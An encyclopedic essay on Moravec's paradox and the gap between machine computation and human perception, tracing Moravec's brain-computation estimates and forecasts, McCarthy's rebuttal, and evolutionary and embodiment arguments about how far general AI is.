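# The gap between machine computation and human perception as a measure of progress toward general AI

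## What the gap is and how it came to be noticed

In the 1950s computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads. They couldn't find and outline every cat in a photograph, which people do without effort, until the 2010s. AI researchers have remarked since their field began that how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates the point with these two tasks.

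The gap is that machines do worse than people at recognising things, finding their way and handling objects, even though they are strong at calculation and formal reasoning. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the closely related observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, have been easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking. It is a paradox only in the loose sense that most people, including many early AI researchers, expected the opposite. Since the 1970s researchers have also used the gap to judge how far machines are from general AI, meaning a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks (definitions differ on whether physical tasks count).

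### Why seeing, moving and handling are hard to program

Recognition means saying what is in a scene and where. A camera gives a computer a grid of numbers, one or a few for each point of the picture, and nothing in the grid marks where a cat ends and a sofa begins. The same cat produces a different grid in every pose and every light. Different things can also produce the same numbers. A white wall in shadow and a grey wall in sunshine may come out equally bright, and a small object close by can cover as much of the picture as a large one farther away. People resolve these ambiguities at a glance because they know a great deal about cats, walls and shadows. A programmer has to put that knowledge into the machine or find a way for the machine to learn it.

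Navigation adds movement and time. A robot crossing a room has to work out where it is from sensors that misread and wheels that slip. Meanwhile, someone may close a door or step into its path, so that a plan that was sound ten seconds ago now ends in a collision. In chess, by contrast, the pieces stay where the players put them, and the rules fix every legal move. Moravec knew the difficulty first-hand. His doctoral work at Stanford, finished in 1980, used a computer to steer a cart with a television camera by remote control through obstacle courses.

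Manipulation, the grasping, moving and using of objects with a hand or gripper, requires a machine to combine recognition with movement and also to handle physical contact. Minsky (1986) describes an early attempt in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to make a robot that could build with children's blocks. They and their students made a mechanical hand with touch and pressure sensors in its fingertips and connected a television camera to the computer. They wrote programs to find the edges of the blocks and recognise the hand. When those worked badly, they added others that used touch to check whether a block was where it appeared to be. Further programs steered the hand around obstacles, planned the construction, and checked after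 each step that the planned move had happened. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Even then there were surprises, such as the need to stop the robot from reusing blocks already in the tower.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is otherwise critical of Moravec's paradox, makes the same point in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). The hard part of building a robot that beats chess grandmasters is getting it to move the pieces, rather than choose the moves.

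A child doesn't need to be told to leave the bottom of the tower alone, and few people could list the many other things of this kind that they know. Recognition, navigation and manipulation share this difficulty. An article from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, compares multiplication with recognising cats. People multiply by consciously following rules, which a programmer can write down, but they can't describe how they recognise a cat, so the programmer has no rules to work from. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

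Machine learning can get around the problem because the software adjusts itself to fit examples, so nobody has to state the rule. Computers eventually learned to find the cats this way. But the method needs examples, and photographs are much easier to collect than examples of hands doing things.

Arithmetic involves almost none of these problems. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes a clerk as handling a few simple symbols on a featureless field, whereas the clerk's ancestors worked in complex visual and social settings. Before a calculation starts, a person has already turned the messy world into digits for the machine.

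### From the first computers to Moravec's paradox

Minsky recalls in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that engineers built the first computers for large numerical calculations. Programs that could reason soon followed. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that proved mathematical logic theorems that college students found hard, and a few of its proofs were new. In 1965 Daniel Bobrow wrote a program that solved many algebra problems of the kind that begin "Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father". It used a couple of hundred facts about words and some crude tricks, such as guessing that "is" means "equals", and had no information connecting age with time.

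Educated adults struggled with these things, so success at them looked like success at the hardest part of intelligence. According to a history cited in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. The review also repeats Moravec's claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. On such a view, seeing and walking would be minor problems to solve later.

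The best-known example of that confidence is a plan for the summer of 1966. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July, set out how summer workers at MIT would build "a significant part of a visual system", with the job split among eleven named people. The plan was more limited than the popular story, in which MIT gave a student the whole problem of vision as a holiday exercise. The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face in a single colour or texture, against a plain background. In August the scenes would include objects with harder surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and after that tools and cups.

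So Papert did not expect a student to solve vision by September, but the two months or so he allowed for getting from nothing to recognizing cups and tools were far too little. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's vision research at length, including some work that ran into February 1970. Most of the difficulty turned out to be in moving from plain bricks to ordinary household objects, a step Papert had tentatively scheduled for August.

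By the 1980s several researchers had drawn a general lesson from disappointments like this one. Minsky drew his from work on the block-building robot. He and his colleagues had found many everyday problems much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard, and he concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He argued in the same book that people notice a mental process mainly when it falters, so their offhand judgments of which abilities are simple deserve little trust.

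In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec stated the observation in the form now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. His explanation was that evolution has had vastly longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract thought. Six years later, in *The Language Instinct*, the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

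People remember Pinker's version, which makes the broadest claim. Minsky had said that people intuitively misjudge difficulty, and Moravec had compared two particular groups of skills. Pinker's sentence reads like a law covering all tasks, and from it he predicted that intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while those of gardeners and cooks would stay secure.

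### A shortage of power, a shortage of skill, or a reversed order

"The gap" can mean three things. The first is a shortfall in computing power, where the machine carries out fewer operations per second than a brain seems to. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) put this shortfall at a factor of about a million. The second is a shortfall in performance, where the machine does a task worse than a person does. The third is a reversed order of difficulty, where machines master what people find hard before what people find easy. Moravec thought that all three went together, but they don't have to.

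In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with what Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated was a thirtieth of the human brain's computing power. In other work, machines may have enough computing power and still fall short of people. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, about what a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, can do. Yet he expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer than programmers. His estimate spans a factor of a hundred, but data centres hold thousands of these chips. If he is even nearly right, a lack of raw speed can't be what prevents robots from doing a plumber's work.

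McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought AI was short of ideas rather than computing power. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times faster. He also thought the computers of 1976 might reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough.

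The cats in the photograph show the difference between a gap in performance and a reversed order of abilities. According to Erdil, in the 2010s software caught up with people at outlining the cats, so the performance gap on that task has closed. But multiplication still came some sixty years earlier, and later progress doesn't change that order.

It also matters how strictly one takes the word "reversed". Erdil says only that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines correlate weakly at best. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an essay on how people misuse the idea, likewise argues that the two are unaligned rather than opposite. Many tasks don't fit a reversal. Narayanan mentions tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and machines, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. That people fold laundry easily is a reason to expect laundry-folding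 robots late if the order is reversed, but no reason to expect them late or early if the two kinds of difficulty are merely unaligned.

### Predicting an order and predicting a date

People use the gap to measure how much of human ability machines still lack, reasoning that if machines can't yet do what a one-year-old does, high exam marks overstate their progress toward general AI. They also use it to argue for longer AI timelines, that is, for later forecasts of when a stated level of AI will exist. Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-serving AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable, because half a century of work had barely brought computers level with insects. Today people making this argument point to the slow progress of robots instead.

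Both uses tend to confuse a claim about the order in which abilities arrive with a claim about the date of general AI. An image from the same 1998 essay by Moravec helps to separate them. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computers are a flood rising over it. The height of the land gives the order in which machines overtake people, but the dates depend on how fast the water rises, which the landscape doesn't show. Moravec believed that the flood would cover the peaks within another half century. He based that figure on trends in computer hardware, so a reader could accept his ordering of abilities and still expect the flood to take ten years or three hundred.

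Erdil expects the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and software engineering, to be automated before work that demands dexterity, but he gives no years for either. To get from such a ranking to a date for general AI, one also needs a rate of progress and a decision about whether general AI includes the peaks.

There are three broad views of what the gap shows. Moravec thought it came mainly from a shortage of computing power, and that cheaper hardware would close it on a predictable schedule. Others take its persistence, especially in robotics, as a sign that machines still lack much of what brains do, and conclude that general AI is decades away. A third group thinks the gap is weak evidence about general AI, either because the pattern reflects which problems researchers find interesting, as Narayanan argues in his AI as Normal Technology essay, or because an AI could do much of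 the world's work from a computer without handling physical objects.

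## The view that the gap was a shortage of computing power

Moravec thought that arithmetic had misled people about how powerful early computers were. A computer adds two numbers with as few switching operations as its designers can manage, while a person doing the sum by hand makes very inefficient use of a brain that evolved for other work. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he describes tens of billions of neurons together processing about one digit a second. Rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would do a trillion calculations a second and outperform the early computers a millionfold. On this account, early computers beat people at arithmetic because people are so bad at it, and the machines' weakness became apparent only when researchers gave them tasks that brains do efficiently, such as seeing.

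If the gap is a shortage of computing power, it can be measured in operations per second. One can estimate how many operations per second human vision takes, compare that with what a computer can do, and use the falling price of computing to project when the gap will close. Moravec did this several times between the 1970s and 2004.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's 1998 essay on brains and hardware answered a serious objection to this view, that robots hardly improved between 1960 and 1990 even though computing became vastly cheaper. He argued that robots had not benefited, because general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed this to money. AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines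 in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. As prices fell, they got cheaper machines, and more of them, rather than faster ones. The three decades of disappointing robots were therefore evidence about only one level of computing power, which Moravec estimated was barely enough for an insect.

After 1990 the computing power available to robots doubled every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across country and find their way down office corridors. Moravec could now match tasks with the power they needed. Following a white line had taken 1 MIPS, tracking a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles do, 10 MIPS, and following a road about 100 MIPS. He estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, because programs running at 10 MIPS could already do it in about an hour, and a machine a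 thousand times faster would need a few seconds.

This is good evidence that power mattered, but software was improving too. In 1980 Moravec's cart at Stanford took five hours to cover 30 metres, guided by a 1-MIPS computer that mapped a few dozen points. Twenty years later a program on a 1,000-MIPS computer built a map from about 100,000 distance measurements, using a similar number of camera views. The faster computer would have achieved much less without programming shortcuts Moravec had found in 1992, which cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold.

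Extra power also changed which methods were worth using. The best vision programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted for efficiency, but at 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples did better. Software for reading printed text made the same shift.

### The 1976 estimate

Moravec's 1976 essay on raw power compares AI with early aviation. Flight is very hard with a weak engine, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Moravec then tried to estimate how much computing power AI needed, starting from the eye.

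The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points. Near the retina, thin layers of neurons each apply one simple operation across the whole picture, such as picking out edges or motion. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers. Moravec assumed it does as much work for its thickness as they do, which gives a thousand operations per picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second. By this estimate, the visual system performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points.

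He compared this with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. A tightly written program for one simple operation, subtracting from each point the average brightness around it, took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. To do what the visual system does in one second, a PDP-10 would need 10,000 times 160 seconds, or 1.6 million seconds, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

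Moravec then lowered the figure because a general-purpose computer, unlike the optic nerve, need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He cut it by what he called an order of magnitude (in fact a factor of 16), leaving 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he put the visual cortex at about a tenth of the brain, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to a million PDP-10s.

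He reached a similar number by counting switches. If a brain has 40 billion neurons and each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, it can generate 40 trillion bits a second. He rated the PDP-10 at no more than about 10 million bits a second. The ratio is about four million, but the estimate was rough enough that he called it a million.

These numbers depend heavily on how the computers are programmed and wired. Moravec thought the job would take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s if the programs were written in Lisp, the usual language of AI research. Taking the computers apart and rewiring their components as special-purpose circuits would cut the number drastically, perhaps to a single machine, according to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he revised in 1978. The same visual system could therefore require one PDP-10 or ten million.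 If better design could reduce the shortage of computing power this much, then the shortage was partly one of ideas, which is close to what his critics said.

### The retina estimate

In the 1980s Moravec redid the calculation from the retina, because biologists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system and robot vision programs by then did something comparable. Moravec (1998), *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the mature version. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals whether there is an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections about ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

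The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Moravec also estimated that the brain holds 100 million megabytes of memory, if each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte.

The estimate for the retina is fairly solid because it compares a known circuit with programs that do a similar job. The step from retina to brain is much weaker, and Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation". He scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Their size is a reason to think they do more work, but not that the work increases in proportion to size. If he had scaled by the number of neurons, using his own figures of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in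 the brain, the multiplier would have been 1,000 and the answer 10<sup>12</sup>, a hundred times lower.

Both ways of scaling assume that the rest of the brain computes at about the same rate as the part that handles vision. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that most of the brain "remains mysterious", and said only that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

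The result also comes to only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. To write such a program, a programmer has to work out what the group computes or find another way to get the same result. Moravec was estimating how much power a machine would need once people had solved that problem, so he assumed much of what was in dispute.

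The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation in *Brain limits* but got a different figure for the retina. He supposed that each fibre's signal takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats them 100 times a second instead of ten, which gives 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second. For the brain he relied on counts of nerve cells. Estimates at the time ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, so he put the brain at 100 to 10,000 times the retina, or between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Combining the lowest and highest values that the two men used at each step widens the range to between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, so the same method gives estimates that differ by a factor of up to ten thousand.

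Moravec thought that chess supported his figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The match therefore fits a figure ten times higher or lower equally well.

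Moravec's last estimate is at the bottom of Erdil's 2024 range for the brain, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Even if Moravec's estimate was too low by a factor of a hundred, his forecast of when cheap computers would match the brain could still be roughly right. When computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by about seven years. When it doubles every two years, the shift is about thirteen years.

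### How the estimates and dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed thirty years of his own forecasts. He first estimated the computing power required at about a trillion operations a second, then raised the figure to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s when he turned to the retina, and to 100 trillion in the 1990s when he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume. He also moved his predicted dates later.

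Moravec remembered his first forecast as being for an Apollo-scale project that might link a million chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars. His 1976 essay made a bolder forecast, that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. A small computer with extra memory then cost about $1,000 and was somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors spread into cars and washing machines, and then tenfold in the next five. The long-run trend he had charted was tenfold every five years, so the forecast counted on an extra factor of ten from a boom that was only starting.

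| Written | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine and date he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10<sup>12</sup> | $1 million machine, about 1986 |
| 1978 | about 10<sup>12</sup> | $10 million machine, by the end of the century |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | home computer for about $1,000, in the 2020s |

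Between 1976 and 1998, the predicted date slipped by about forty years. About 25 of those years came from a harder target. The machine he forecast in 1998 was to do a hundred times as much as the one he forecast in 1976, at a thousandth of the cost. That is a 100,000-fold improvement, which takes 25 years at a rate of tenfold every five years. The other fifteen years or so reflect prices that fell more slowly than he had hoped in 1976.

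Moravec also gave dates for robots, which need programs as well as hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. They would perform a billion operations a second and, with the right software, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In 2000 he thought the first broadly competent robots might come by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he said they might arrive by 2020, with 10,000 MIPS. Robots with human abilities were to follow within 50 years.

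The price of computing can't be used to predict how long the programs will take to write, so Moravec based that estimate on evolution. In 1978 he noted that about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, as he saw it, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so by analogy "truly smart machines" were due by 2010. In the 2003 article's revised version, self-contained robots had taken about 20 years to make progress that took evolution some 200 million, so the 350 million years from guppies to people might take about 35 more. Both estimates work only if the time evolution spent on a step is a fair measure of how hard the step is for engineers, which Moravec asked his readers to accept without arguing for it.

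### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* is dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay. McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism but doubted that speed could make up for missing ideas. He also called "simply false" Moravec's claim that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" which the machines of the day were too slow to run, a claim on which much of the essay depends.

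McCarthy supported this with Moravec's own numbers. If vision takes a thousand simple operations and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, it can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. The newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time on his research. So if Moravec knew how to do vision by brute force and lacked only speed, he could run the program slowly on a single photograph and show people the result. Moravec had reduced his estimate by a factor of 16 to account for operations that a program could skip, and McCarthy thought the factor should be larger. Even a factor of 16 would cut the PDP-10's time to under three hours.

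Nobody produced such a demonstration. That is strong evidence against the claim that the solutions were known, because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that researchers needed more power to find the solutions, as Moravec's own work shows. His program for steering a cart took several minutes to process each camera frame, and he needed to run it on tens of frames, which took hours, to see whether a change had helped. He explained in the 1978 revision of *Today's Computers* that he couldn't reasonably try some promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, making ordinary runs take days or weeks. At McCarthy's 160,000 seconds a picture, testing a single change on twenty pictures would occupy a PDP-10 for 37 days.

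The two men also disagreed about the evidence from animals. Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be very hard to construct, because octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved it more or less separately. McCarthy answered that evolution can't reach every design that an engineer could, so animals' use of networks of neurons is no argument for building machines the same way. He granted, though, that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. They still disagreed about whether that increase was necessary and whether it would be enough.

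In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an article for lay readers, McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

### The forecast against present hardware

Moravec's later hardware forecasts were good. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, as Moravec reported that April. At that price a million dollars bought between one and two trillion operations a second, so the target he set in 1976 for about 1986 was met about eighteen years late.

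In 1998, Moravec predicted that a home computer costing about $1,000 would perform 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second at some point in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 10<sup>14</sup> floating-point operations a second. Inflation has roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1998, so the list price is close to the one he predicted, although the card also needs a computer to run in and shops have often charged more. Moravec estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak, so it is impressive that he predicted the right decade.

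The match is inexact because Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, whereas a graphics card reaches full speed only when it does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. Vision programs and neural networks (programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust to examples) do work this way, so the comparison is reasonable for perception.

Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had throughout the history of computing, at about one megabyte per MIPS, so his brain-sized computer needed 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000, about a three-thousandth of that. Whether a machine needs that much memory to match a person is as uncertain as the synapse count behind the figure, but by his own estimates the card has enough speed and too little memory.

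His view implies that robots should have been catching up for some time, since sufficiently powerful chips are already on sale. The clearest test is at the bottom of his scale, where he was most specific. He estimated that robots able to do almost any simple chore would need between 1,000 and 10,000 MIPS. Researchers had 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and at the yearly doubling he had observed, they would have had 10,000 by about 2004. Even at half that pace, they would have had it by 2007. Such robots had not appeared by 2010 or by 2020, and today's robots are still much worse than people at housework, though they can use far faster computers. The computing power he thought sufficient for handling objects was therefore not enough, and the claim would still be wrong if his figures were off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

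His view held up better for image recognition, which improved sharply in 2012, when researchers trained a large neural network on graphics cards. The result also allows a rough rerun of McCarthy's test. That network needs on the order of a billion operations to label one photograph, so a computer as slow as a PDP-10 could have done it within hours if it had somewhere to store the network's 60 million learned values. To that extent McCarthy was right that the computers of 1976 could do far more than anyone had got out of them. But nobody knew how to write such a program by hand, and training the network took roughly 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 thousands of years.

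McCarthy was right that the brute-force solutions weren't known, and on the evidence so far he was probably right that the AI methods of 1976 would not have been enough at any speed. There is little to support his belief that the computers of the day were powerful enough, except that they could run some programs that only much larger machines can produce. Moravec was right that perception needed far more computing power than AI researchers had, and that they would find better methods once they got it. But in 2000 he also wrote that his approach "demands no great theories or insights". Neural networks turned out to be the method that made use of the added power, but in 1991 he had listed them among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then stall on real problems.

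His 1991 essay predicted robots with human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and his 2003 article predicted them around 2050. Both dates are still in the future. By 2003 he expected the necessary hardware about twenty years before the robots, so the delay so far doesn't refute him on that point. He allowed those twenty years for developing the software, and he couldn't estimate that time from the price of chips.

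## The view that the gap puts general AI decades away

Robots are still bad at housework even though they can use computers far faster than Moravec thought they would need. Some researchers conclude that machines lack something more computing power won't supply, so general AI is decades away. They disagree about what is missing. One argument is that evolution spent most of its time on perception and movement, which makes these the hardest human skills to copy. Another is that thinking depends on perceiving and acting, so a machine that can't do those things well can't be generally intelligent. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also makes an argument about cost. He expects AI to lose most of its speed advantage over people as it takes on more of their ordinary work.

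### Old skills are the hard ones

Moravec's evolutionary explanation in *Mind Children* depends on how old the skills are. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If skills that have evolved for longer are harder to copy, engineers should find seeing and moving hard and reasoning comparatively easy.

Moravec didn't think the gap put general AI far off, because he expected cheap computing to make up for evolution's head start. The view that general AI is decades away also assumes that general AI must include evolutionarily old skills such as perception, and that engineers will need decades to match what natural selection achieved.

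Age alone can't explain the paradox, as Erdil pointed out in his 2024 essay on it. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. He therefore added a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal that signals well gains little if the rest of its species understands badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is valuable but too recent for selection to have refined it much. Selection is slow even when the benefit is large. In laboratory bacteria, for example, antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common.

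Erdil then asked what selection could have improved. The genome is too small to store the brain's individual connections. At one byte per synapse, as Moravec also assumed, they would fill 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per base pair the figure is nearer 750 megabytes. Either way, the connections hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, and people share a significant part of the genome with plants, which have no nervous system. Genes can set the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts, but the rest has to come from experience.

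Erdil compares evolution to the engineers who choose a neural network's design and training method, and a person's upbringing to the training itself. At 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a brain performs between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. When Erdil wrote, developers were already training their leading models with more computing power than that, and with much more data than a person takes in. If AI systems learned as efficiently as brains, he reasons, they would already be superhuman, so brains must have better learning methods, at least for the skills that evolution selected for. Brains have no such advantage at reading, where many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

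The genome argument supports Moravec's ordering but weakens the case for a long wait. Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience of the world, but the genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, too little to store that much detail. Whatever natural selection found must therefore be a fairly short recipe. Engineers may take a very long time to find it, but once they have it they can copy it into every robot, so the gap could stay wide for decades and then close within a few years. Some of the recipe may also be ready-made skill, since a foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much from experience.

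#### Low variation between people

Erdil also offers an explanation for why people misjudge difficulty. They call a task hard when the best performers are far better than the typical person, but long periods of natural selection tend to remove such differences because everyone inherits roughly the same refined design. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, for example, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. People therefore rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than muscle control. Erdil argues that the true order is the reverse, and that a narrow spread of ability suggests a task will be hard for machines.

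In an Epoch AI podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil measured the spread in human chess ability. A middling club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. Chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain from faster computers and better software combined to go from the lower rating to the higher. Players' brains differ very little in size or energy use, so Erdil concludes that natural selection never tuned them for chess. Barnett contrasted this with assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and hardly anyone does far better than the rest.

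The rule is shaky. Most adults can repeat about five to nine digits after hearing them once, a narrow range, yet computers have been better at this since the 1940s. A narrow spread may reflect a limit that all brains share and machines don't, or it may reflect practice, since everyone handles objects from infancy while few people study chess for long. Erdil tries to allow for practice by comparing people with equal training, but almost every adult has practice at handling objects, so there is almost no untrained group to compare. He presents the spread as one signal among many and accepts that it has counterexamples.

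He also applies it to abilities that don't involve hands or eyes, such as carrying out a long plan, adapting it when circumstances change, and using common sense. These abilities look ordinary because nearly everyone has them, but Erdil suspects that evolution optimised them heavily. His example in early 2025 was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had read many guides to the game and could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it took about three days to find its way out.

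This extension makes the argument relevant to office work as well as to robots, but machines have also improved quickly in this area. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. It later put Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, so they leave out much of what Erdil meant by common sense. Still, the results suggest that machines are getting better at sustained computer work faster than one would expect if it were as hard to automate as he feared.

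### Thinking that depends on perceiving and acting

The evolutionary argument ranks skills by difficulty, but it doesn't imply that one skill depends on another. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the stronger claim that some do. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he attacked the assumption behind most AI research of the time, that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, with cameras and motors as attachments that translate the world into symbols and back.

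Brooks objected that no single translation suits every purpose. In a standard puzzle of the period, a monkey has to work out how to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above which. That description is useless if the monkey has to decide whether the bananas are rotten. What a system needs to perceive depends on what it is trying to do, so Brooks thought that researchers couldn't finish the reasoning part first and leave perception to somebody else.

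He instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system has to connect its internal representations to the physical world through sensors and motors. Typed input and output don't provide that connection. On this view, a program that only exchanges text with people can't become intelligent in the full sense, however well it reasons, and general AI has to wait for machines that can cope with the physical world.

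Brooks supported this with the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge is a few hundred. He inferred that language, reason and expertise are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He credited Moravec with an earlier version of the claim.

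Brooks acknowledged that the same timetable could support the opposite conclusion. Progress became very fast once evolution had produced symbols, so perhaps symbols are the key invention, and AI researchers can start there and skip the slow part. He answered that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. The timetable can't settle the matter, because it shows when abilities appeared in one line of animals but not whether the later ones could exist without the earlier ones.

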